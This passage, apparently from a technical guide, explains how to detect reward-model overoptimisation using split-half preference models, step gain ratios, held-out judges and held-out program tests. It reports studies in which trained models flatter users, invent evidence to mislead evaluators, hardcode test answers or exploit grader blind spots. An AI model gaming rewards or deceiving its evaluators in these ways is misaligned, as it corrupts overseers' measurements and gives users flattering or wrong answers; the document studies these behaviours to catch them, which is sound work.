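Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that reliability alone can predict a gain very badly. They reweighted a fixed set of summaries towards those that a GPT-4o judge scored highly, and human ratings rose by 0.068 on average. A forecast that ignored how the judge's errors related to quality missed by 0.151, a larger error than predicting no gain would have given. A forecast that also used the relationship between judge scores and human ratings missed by 0.012.

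### Measuring the correlation

The correlation must be computed across responses to the same prompt. If both PMs score some prompts higher than others, pooling responses from different prompts makes the PMs look more alike than they are when choosing between answers.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference with a GPT-5 judge and four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the response the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the gain from perfect selection. In the normal model this share equals the within-prompt correlation, so the model predicts 27%, which is fairly close. Ties may explain some of the shortfall, since the judge gave equal scores to two-thirds of the pairs. Using the overall correlation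 instead would have predicted 47%, more than twice the actual share.

A team can sample eight responses to each of 500 prompts from the initial policy, subtract each prompt's average from both PMs' scores, and correlate what remains. If the correlation is 0.80, its standard error is only about 0.006, so a precise estimate takes little compute.

The correlation should be measured on responses from the initial policy, because selecting high-scoring responses lowers it even when nothing is wrong. If two PMs have a correlation of 0.80 over all responses, it drops to about 0.38 among the 1% that the train PM scores highest. The slope of the regression line is still 0.80, but the selected responses all have similar train scores, so independent error accounts for most of the remaining variation in the other PM's scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* proves that, with normal distributions,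 the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks to zero in the extreme tail while the goal keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that, with other distributions, the correlation in the tail can turn negative and the goal can fall without limit.

Retraining the same model gives an idea of what to expect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that retrained copies of one small reward model ordered 15–19% of same-prompt pairs differently. For jointly normal scores, the share of pairs that two PMs order alike is

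1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

so those disagreements correspond to correlations of about 0.83 to 0.89. Two PMs trained on different halves of the labels should usually correlate less than that. A correlation of 0.80 between a train PM and a test PM is therefore no cause for alarm.

### Reading successive checkpoints

Once the team knows the correlation, it can compute a gain ratio for each step between checkpoints by dividing the change in the test PM's score by the change in the train PM's score. Each ratio should be close to the correlation as long as the policy is doing something like ordinary selection. A ratio well below the correlation means the newest gains depend more on the train PM's own errors than the early gains did.

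Here is an invented run, with a correlation of 0.80 and both PMs on the same scale:

| Checkpoint | Train gain | Test gain | Gain ratio since the start | Step ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.55 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.44 | −0.15 |

The first step matches the correlation exactly. The test PM's score is already 0.20 behind the train PM's, but mild selection would produce the same gap, so there is no sign of overfitting at this step.

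The second step is slightly low at 0.75. A difference of 0.05 could easily be noise, so this alone isn't a reason to stop.

In the third step, the test PM's score rises by 0.35, less than half the 0.80 expected from ordinary selection, so the policy is probably exploiting the train PM. Quality may still have improved, by about 0.26 if it still made up three-quarters of what the test PM rewards, as in the best-of-16 example. But that proportion came from the initial policy's responses and may not hold for the responses in this step.

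In the fourth step the test PM's score falls while the train PM's keeps rising. A fixed positive correlation can't produce that, so the relationship between the two PMs has changed. The fourth checkpoint may still be much better than the initial policy, since its test gain of 1.75 is more than double the first checkpoint's. But the last step of training seems to have made the policy no better and perhaps worse.

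The ratio since the start is slow to show the problem. It is still 0.63 at the third checkpoint because it averages the bad step with two good ones. In the 2022 experiment, where the curves diverged after about 150,000 samples, step ratios would probably have dropped before the gap was easy to see.

The ratio is reliable only when the checkpoints are far enough apart. If the train PM's score has risen by only 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the test PM's rise changes the ratio by 0.5.

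Dividing by the train PM's gain also avoids the problems with KL as a measure of optimisation. When Choi and colleagues trained a 3B model with DPO, its gain was about half what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same KL. A test curve may therefore look flat against KL because the policy isn't optimising the train PM very effectively, and the step ratio distinguishes this from overfitting.

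### When the scores aren't normal

A step ratio can also drift away from the correlation because the scores aren't normally distributed. Choi and colleagues give a formula for the start of the curve. Let z be the proxy score, scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the initial responses, and let j be the deviation of the human rating from its average. For small KL,

gain in human rating ≈ A√KL + B × KL

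A = √2 × average of jz

B = average of jz² − (2/3) × (average of jz) × (average of z³)

A measures how well the proxy and the ratings agree, and B measures how the curve bends. B is zero when the scores are normally distributed. If B is negative, for example because responses with extreme proxy scores are worse than a straight line would predict, the gain starts to level off. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore produce different curves.

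A split-half test can use the same formula with the test PM's score in place of the human rating, although Choi and colleagues didn't try this. Comparing the result with the train PM's own curve shows whether to expect the gain ratio to drift from the start. In their data the curve bent only slightly, with B typically contributing 1–13% of the predicted gain. But they checked only up to 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 usually exceeds that.

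For stronger selection, the team's own best-of-n curves are a more practical benchmark. If best-of-64 raises the train PM's score by 2 points and the test PM's by 1.4, then a reinforcement learning checkpoint with a train gain of 2 should have a test gain of about 1.4, even if the correlation predicts a different gain. This works only for train gains that best-of-n can reach.

### How much of the difference is noise

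Because both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the team can subtract one test score from the other for each prompt. If there are 500 prompts and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the average difference is 1.2 / √500, or 0.054, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.11.

In the invented run, the second step's test gain of 0.75 has an interval from 0.64 to 0.86, which includes the expected gain of 0.80. The third step's interval, 0.24 to 0.46, is far below the expected gain. The test score fell at the fourth step, where the interval of −0.26 to −0.04 only just excludes zero but is also far below the expected gain. With 2,000 prompts, the intervals would shrink from ±0.11 to about ±0.05.

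These intervals treat the train PM's gain as exact. The team can allow for its noise by computing, for each prompt,

change in test score − ρ × change in train score

and checking whether the average differs from zero. For the third step the average is 0.35 − 0.80, or −0.45. This also tends to reduce the noise, because a prompt where one checkpoint happened to write an unusually good answer affects both terms.

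Neighbouring steps are not independent, because they share a checkpoint. If the second checkpoint's samples happen to score too high, the second step looks better than it was and the third looks worse. A single low ratio between two normal ones is worth checking with fresh samples before anyone acts on it.

Scoring on fresh prompts removes the bias from an estimate but not the noise. When Hu and Tang rescored their self-improving systems on 64 unused questions, the average overstatement disappeared, but individual estimates of the gain were still typically off by about 6 percentage points.

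The ±0.11 covers only the uncertainty from measuring the step on 500 prompts, for these two PMs and this policy run. A new split of the labels, or just new seeds, would change all three models and might change the result. More prompts can't reduce the uncertainty from splits and seeds.

Suppose the team repeats the whole test twice, and the third-step ratios are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.25, with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.18. With only three values, the 95% interval for the average is ±0.45, or −0.05 to 0.85, which includes 0.80. Five runs with the same standard deviation would narrow the interval to ±0.22. Few teams have the budget for five policy runs, so many will have to treat one run's result as a strong hint about that run and a weaker one about the method.

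When there are several runs, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski offer a good way to combine the two sources of noise. They draw prompts and training seeds at random with replacement, evaluate the model from every drawn seed on every drawn prompt, and repeat, so the resulting interval reflects both sources. The method needs a reasonable number of seeds, because resampling only two or three tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

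### False alarms

A fall in the test PM's score doesn't prove that quality fell. The test PM was trained on the same kinds of responses as the train PM, so its training data includes just as little of what the optimised policy writes. The covariate shift that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes therefore affects the test PM too, and measuring that effect would require new labels.

Suppose the policy starts adding a comparison table to every answer because the train PM happens to score tables highly. If tables are rare in both halves of the labels, each PM's scores for them depend partly on chance, so the test PM may happen to score them low. The test score then falls even if people find the tables useful.

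Averaging over 500 prompts gives a narrow interval but doesn't remove the test PM's error, because every answer contains a table and the test PM makes the same mistake on each one. A test PM could also happen to overrate tables, which would hide a real problem.

However, training pushes the policy towards responses that the train PM overrates, so the train PM's errors on those responses tend to be positive. Training does not select for the test PM's independent errors, so they are about as likely to be positive as negative. A falling test score is therefore still evidence against the policy, though weaker evidence than it appears to be.

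Training additional test PMs shows how much the result varies between them. Suppose the team trains four test PMs with different seeds, and the changes in their scores over the fourth step have a standard deviation of 0.3. A fall of 0.15 in one PM's score would mean little, but falls in all four would be harder to dismiss. Training PMs on new splits of the labels would be more informative than changing only the seed, but each new split also needs a new train PM and policy run, because a test PM must not share labels with the train PM.

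Reading the responses can settle some cases. The yogurt refusals in *Which Preferences to Train On?* clearly show that the held-out reward model was right. On that dataset, policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness got worse at both harmlessness and helpfulness. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, a second dataset where the prompts really were harmful and refusing was correct. When the test score falls, it helps to sort the prompts by how much each contributed to the fall and read the worst ones first.

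## Errors that both preference models share

When the two preference models (PMs) overrate the same thing, both scores rise and the gap between them stays small, so nobody has a reason to look further. This is worse than a false alarm, which wastes some of a team's time.

Suppose the policy learns to open every answer by praising the question, and each PM gives 0.5 points for praise that people don't value. Both scores rise by 0.5 while quality stays the same. The step ratio is 1.0, which looks better than the 0.80 expected from ordinary selection in the earlier example. A step ratio above the correlation therefore shows only that both PMs reward the latest change, which could be a real improvement or a shared error.

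Shared errors can come from the labels, from the language models that the preference models start from, or from a lack of labels for the kind of response the optimised policy produces.

### Biases in the labels

Some shared errors come from the labels. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred responses with dead links, even though their instructions said that lying isn't helpful and Bai and colleagues describe dead links as probably one of the easiest lies to debunk. Any random split puts this preference into both halves, so repeating the test with new splits won't reveal it. More labels from the same people would only help both preference models learn it more precisely.

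Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when label bias of this kind changes a policy. They study sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each pair of responses, one agreeing and one correcting, they take the log odds that annotators choose the agreeing one, then average over pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices, a PM trained on unlimited data will score agreeing responses higher on average than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive.

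Average log odds can give a different result from a simple win rate. Suppose agreeing responses win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, where agreeing would be absurd. They win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log odds is about −0.09, so by that measure the PM slightly favours correction.

Optimisation then amplifies whatever the PM favours. With a heavy KL penalty λ, the share of agreeing responses to a prompt changes by about

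(1/λ) × p × (1 − p) × (average score for agreeing − average score for correcting)

where p is the share in the initial policy. The same formula works for any feature that a response either has or lacks. If the initial policy almost never agrees with a false belief, p is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Reward models with different architectures favoured agreement at similar rates, but they may have erred on different prompts.

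Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because that person may share the misconception. They didn't test this. If they are right, splitting Anthropic's data by annotator would leave the bias in both halves, since all the crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages.

### How strongly labels favour length, style and flattery

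Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such biases in the Skywork preference data and in four reward models trained on it. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The researchers then made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature and compared people's choices with those of reward models. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the average correlation between having more of the feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose differently from most people on more than half of the pairs. A slight imbalance in the labels may therefore produce a strong preference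 in every model trained on them.

Some of these preferences are legitimate. The reward models preferred lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The evidence on flattery is mixed. People chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, whereas language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. This difference matters for teams that get their labels from such judges. However, a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

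### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or verbose. They tested whether a policy would learn to exploit such weaknesses without anyone intending it.

In one task, a 7B model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other task, a 7B model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to check each one. The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against either a reward model built for the task or a general one built from public chatbot comparisons. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in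 a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

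Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering models learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build arguments with subtle fallacies. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

A test preference model trained on more judgements from people like these would probably approve of the same answers. Removing the time limit may not be enough to prevent this. The task-specific reward model learned from evaluators who had no time limit, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted still rose by 24 percentage points. The models were small by current standards, and it's unclear whether a stronger model would get better at the task or at persuasion.

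### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to roll it back on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

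Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weak evidence because it and the new reward signal both measured users' approval. A split-half test on the thumbs ratings would probably have had the same weakness, because any tendency of users to reward flattery would appear in both halves.

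### Errors from the base model

Two PMs can also share preferences that the labels don't contain. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models with different pretraining seeds into an ensemble and trained policies against its average score. They found five exploits that the ensemble didn't prevent:

- Assistants put more of their answers in list form. The share rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members when used alone.
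- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries of news articles, trained for factual accuracy, became too short.
- The news summaries also left out more of the numbers.

Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected responses. The labels therefore showed no obvious preference for lists, yet several reward models rewarded them. Because two of the five ensemble members did not give lists the same jump in reward, a split-half test might have detected this exploit with one pair of preference models and missed it with another.

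A reward model can inherit preferences from its base model before anyone collects a label. Christian and colleagues traced the differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to words. Labels can also introduce a bias towards text from one model family. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project favoured text from Tulu models more than reward models trained on Skywork data did.

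### Why a different model family may not be enough

Using a test PM from another family should make its errors less similar to the train PM's, but language models from different families still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer, and that accurate models did so more than weak ones. In one dataset, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

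*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why less correlated errors may help only a little. Suppose two models judge false claims and wrongly accept them at rates p₁ and p₂. If c is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

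p₁p₂ + c√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, c, is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with a more independent model that lowers c to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 25% of false claims, the overlap is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations, which are averages within and across model families, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations. Shared acceptance of false claims was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

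These models judged fixed claims, whereas training pushes a policy toward responses that its train PM overrates. The results still suggest that choosing PMs from different model families does not guarantee that their errors are independent.

### Responses that neither half contains

Both PMs also have to score kinds of text that nobody labelled, and they may make the same errors on it. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, for example, crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply at each turn, and the conversation continued from that reply. Bai and colleagues explain that, as a result, their models had no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests beyond the first turn. They wanted a "hostage negotiator" policy that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, but the labels mostly showed what to avoid. Two PMs trained on separate halves of these data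 would both lack examples of such replies, and both may score a flat refusal as highly as a better reply.

Responses missing from the preference data become more of a problem as policy training continues. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on a fixed reward model's error, and this limit grows as the policy moves away from the data the reward model learned from. They list response length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain phrases among the patterns that policies exploit.

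Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why several reward models can fail together. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, where the data are ambiguous, but far from the data they may all confidently extrapolate the same trend. For example, two preference models could both keep scoring longer responses higher beyond the lengths that people labelled.

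### A failure that grows while success rises

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *CRITICHACK* that an average can improve while a particular fault gets worse. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained its policy against Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images, and against RoboReward-8B, a separately published reward model. For comparison, they also trained it on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete.

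| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in opening the wrong drawer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Before training, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Success rates looked good in all three runs, so a team that tracked only success would have missed the problem. The problem also appeared on a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training.

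Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good, as it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures alone, this fell to 54%, close to guessing. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which were easy to mark down.

Under mild optimisation, by the same principle that Shapira and colleagues apply to sycophancy, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace, so wrong-drawer attempts didn't need to outscore successes to become more common. Robometer gave them an average of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. RoboReward-8B also scored them well above its average, at 0.95 compared with 0.79. Training against one of these models and scoring with the other would therefore probably have shown both models' scores rising.

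### Reading samples and counting features

To find shared errors, the team has to examine the responses themselves, starting with those that both PMs score highly. If 5% of them have a particular fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

However, the reader must be able to recognise the fault. Someone who doesn't click on links won't notice that they are dead, and the evaluators in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues believed the misleading arguments they read. For part of the sample, the reader should check facts, open links and run code, without a tight time limit.

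Gradual changes are easier to see in counts than in individual responses. Besides length, the team can record the share of answers with lists, the number of links and common opening phrases at every checkpoint, then compare these with the same measures for the preferred and rejected responses in the labelled data. A rise from 8% to 50% in the share of answers with lists would be obvious.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets checked. The habit also spread to responses that didn't use this personality. OpenAI warns that reusing such outputs in preference data can reinforce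 a habit. In a split-half test, the habit could then enter both halves.

OpenAI counted these words only after a researcher noticed them. A team can look for habits that nobody has noticed by comparing how often the initial policy and the latest checkpoint use each word and short phrase. Counts still won't reveal errors of meaning, such as a normal-looking citation to an invented source. A rising count may also be harmless, since people sometimes want a list.

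### Matched pairs

Matched pairs test whether the preference models reward a feature for its own sake. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite a response with more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewritten versions so that traces of rewriting wouldn't favour either one. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error of a preference rate is about 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a large bias.

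The team should score these pairs with both preference models and compare the results with people's choices pair by pair, because overall rates can hide disagreement. The reward models chose sycophantic responses about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority on about 40% of the pairs.

Matched pairs can also show how much of a policy's gain a feature might explain. If adding a list raises both PMs' scores by 0.4 on average, and the share of answers with lists rises from 8% to 50%, lists account for about 0.4 × 0.42, or 0.17 points, of the rise in each PM's average score. This assumes that adding a list raises scores by about the same amount on every prompt.

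Some checks don't need human judgements. Gorbett and colleagues give models two claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A team can test for sycophancy in the same way by writing two versions of a factual question in which the user asserts opposite answers. If a PM scores agreement above correction in both versions, it must be wrong in one of them, and if both PMs do so, they share the error. The check will miss a PM that consistently favours the same false answer.

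Matched-pair tests cover only the features that someone thought to try. A rewrite may also change more than intended, and the human judges may share the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only single-turn questions in English, although sycophancy may be easier to see in longer conversations.

### Breaking results down by prompt and failure

Shared errors often affect only some prompts. For example, the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. An average over all prompts would largely hide an error this concentrated, so the team should report both PMs' gains separately for factual questions, requests for advice, prompts that contain a false belief, and any other types of prompt that matter for the product.

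An unusually large gain in one group is a reason to read that group's responses, though it may be a real improvement. Small groups give noisy results. With 20 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 0.27 points. A breakdown by group will also miss a habit that affects every group equally.

Luo and colleagues' approach for robots can help find likely exploits before training starts. For text, the team would label several hundred of the initial policy's responses as good, as having a particular fault, or as bad in some other way. It would then subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses and average the results within each category. If responses with the fault average above zero on the train PM, training will probably make the fault more common. If they also average above zero on the test PM, the split-half test may not reveal it.

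This check was correct in all nine robot studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. They didn't try it on text, where the nearest equivalent is the best-of-n results on sycophancy. The check can't predict faults that the initial policy never produces, so the team should repeat the labelling on later checkpoints.

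## Checking the verdict against people and other graders

The two graders in a split-half test are trained on labels from the same pool, so they can share errors that an outside grader would reveal. The cheapest outside grader is an existing reward model. Program tests and language-model judges usually cost more. A simulation with a known "true" reward requires separate training runs, and new human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect.

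### Reward models from other datasets

With a public reward model, the team only has to score responses it already has. *Which Preferences to Train On?* did this for policies that balance several goals. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the researchers trained the policies against two small reward models trained on HH-RLHF, then rescored the policies' responses with separately published reward models not used in training.

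This revealed two problems. One was that the policies tended to refuse harmless questions, as in the earlier yogurt example. Policies from every training method in the comparison did this, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed it.

The second problem affected only one method, Rewards-in-Context, which writes target reward values into the prompt and fine-tunes the model on responses that received them. It scored well under the training reward models but far below the reinforcement learning methods under the held-out ones. The researchers concluded that it had fitted the training reward models instead of the goals behind them.

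A split-half test might have caught the second problem but could easily have missed the first, because both halves of HH-RLHF may favour refusals.

An outside reward model may measure something different from the team's labels. The same study used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to score responses from a model optimised for neither. The two reward models ordered pairs of those responses the same way only 26% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If a team's labels are mostly about helpfulness and the outside model mostly measures harmlessness, the outside score may fall while the policy is improving.

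The team can guard against this by measuring the within-prompt correlation between the train preference model (PM) and the outside model on the initial policy's responses, as it would for a test PM. If the correlation is close to zero or negative, the team should choose another outside model. It should also check what data the outside model was trained on, because a model trained on the team's own dataset adds little.

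### Held-out program tests

When the policy writes code, tests can replace the second grader. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave 154 hard programming problems to coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests per problem, and the agents could read and edit the rest. Holding out tests this way is the nearest equivalent to splitting labels at random.

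On the 145 problems with clear specifications, the three agents produced 435 solutions. Only nine passed every visible test but failed a held-out one, and the researchers classified them as follows:

- Two had answers to the visible tests written into the code.
- Three used shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general.
- Four were honest attempts that each failed a single held-out test.

Another three shortcut solutions passed both the visible and the held-out tests, so the held-out tests caught five of the eight flawed solutions that had passed the visible tests. They also raised four false alarms.

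A language-model judge that read the code did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But Gabor and colleagues confirmed only 12 cases of reward hacking, and they concentrated their manual review on solutions that an automated method had flagged. Any hack that every method missed would probably have gone uncounted.

Held-out tests can reveal more if they differ in kind from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the held-out tests checked combinations of them, all of which the specification already required. For example, the visible tests for a database covered joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a held-out test used all three in one query.

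Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On tasks of under 10,000 lines, the worst gap between the visible and held-out pass rates was 21 percentage points. On tasks of over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, so at least one program passed every visible test but failed every held-out one. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The tasks were much longer than those in *EvilGenie*, so test design explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

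Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which also splits tests into visible and hidden sets, cautions that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't in itself evidence of reward hacking. An agent may have tried to build a working database but failed to make the parts fit together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with this explanation. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but not for deciding whether the visible score overstates quality.

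### Held-out judges

Program tests can't check medical advice or scientific explanations, so many researchers now train policies against a language-model judge with a rubric. The rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Holding out a judge means training the policy against one model and grading its answers with another.

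*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected what the training judge had rewarded. The researchers trained a 7B policy on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint, and computed the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

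| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel majority before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39% at first, 65% later |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On medical questions, the weak judge disagreed with the panel about only 17% of criteria before training, but by the end of training the panel rejected about two-thirds of the judge's new credits. A judge that is accurate on the initial policy's responses can therefore be wrong much more often about what training adds. Because a rejection had to be unanimous, the true shares are probably higher.

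The measure resembles the step ratio in a split-half test, since both look only at the latest gains.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern on questions from benchmarks that weren't used in training. They trained an 8B policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and graded the policy every 20 steps with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from about 68% to 46%. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini marked about 40% of all criteria as met when Claude marked them as unmet.

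Claude might simply be a harsher grader, but Yang and colleagues argue that constant harshness would lower its whole curve and couldn't make it fall while the other rose. This is a good reason to look at the shape of the curves instead of the size of the gap. As they acknowledge, the held-out judge's own errors could still change as the policy changes, and the argument doesn't rule this out.

Two judges can also share errors, just as two PMs can. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same. A held-out judge of similar strength to the training judge may therefore miss many of the same faults, so a stronger one is worth paying for. Claude cost Yang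 and colleagues 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which is affordable for a few hundred prompts at each checkpoint.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four runs the measure tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving partway through training while the training reward was still climbing. Preference labels come without a rubric for each prompt, so a team running a split-half test can't use this check directly.

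### When both judges use the same rubric

A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions using the stronger judge, then compared it with the model it started from. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

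On a seven-point scale, the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer. A longer answer can include more of these, and the rubrics barely penalised the errors that came with the extra length.

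The fall in factual correctness is hard to explain as a difference in preference, although the rubric-free judges have their own biases and some patients may prefer the longer answers. In this setting, testing with a held-out judge but the same rubric would have missed most of the problem. A team with preference labels faces a similar risk because the same labelling guidelines shaped both halves of its data. It can have a judge compare responses with and without those guidelines, then read the cases where the verdict changes.

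The team could also hold out part of the rubric, leaving the same criteria out of the reward for the whole run and grading the policy on them separately. *Rubric Dropout* does something similar to make any single criterion harder to exploit. It removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. Because the selection changes at every step, the policy eventually trains on every criterion, so none are held out for a test.

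Near-duplicate criteria would have to stay together, as near-duplicate prompts do when prompts are split. If three criteria are all about clear language and each is independently removed with a 50% chance, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar meanings and remove each group as a whole.

### A simulation with a known answer

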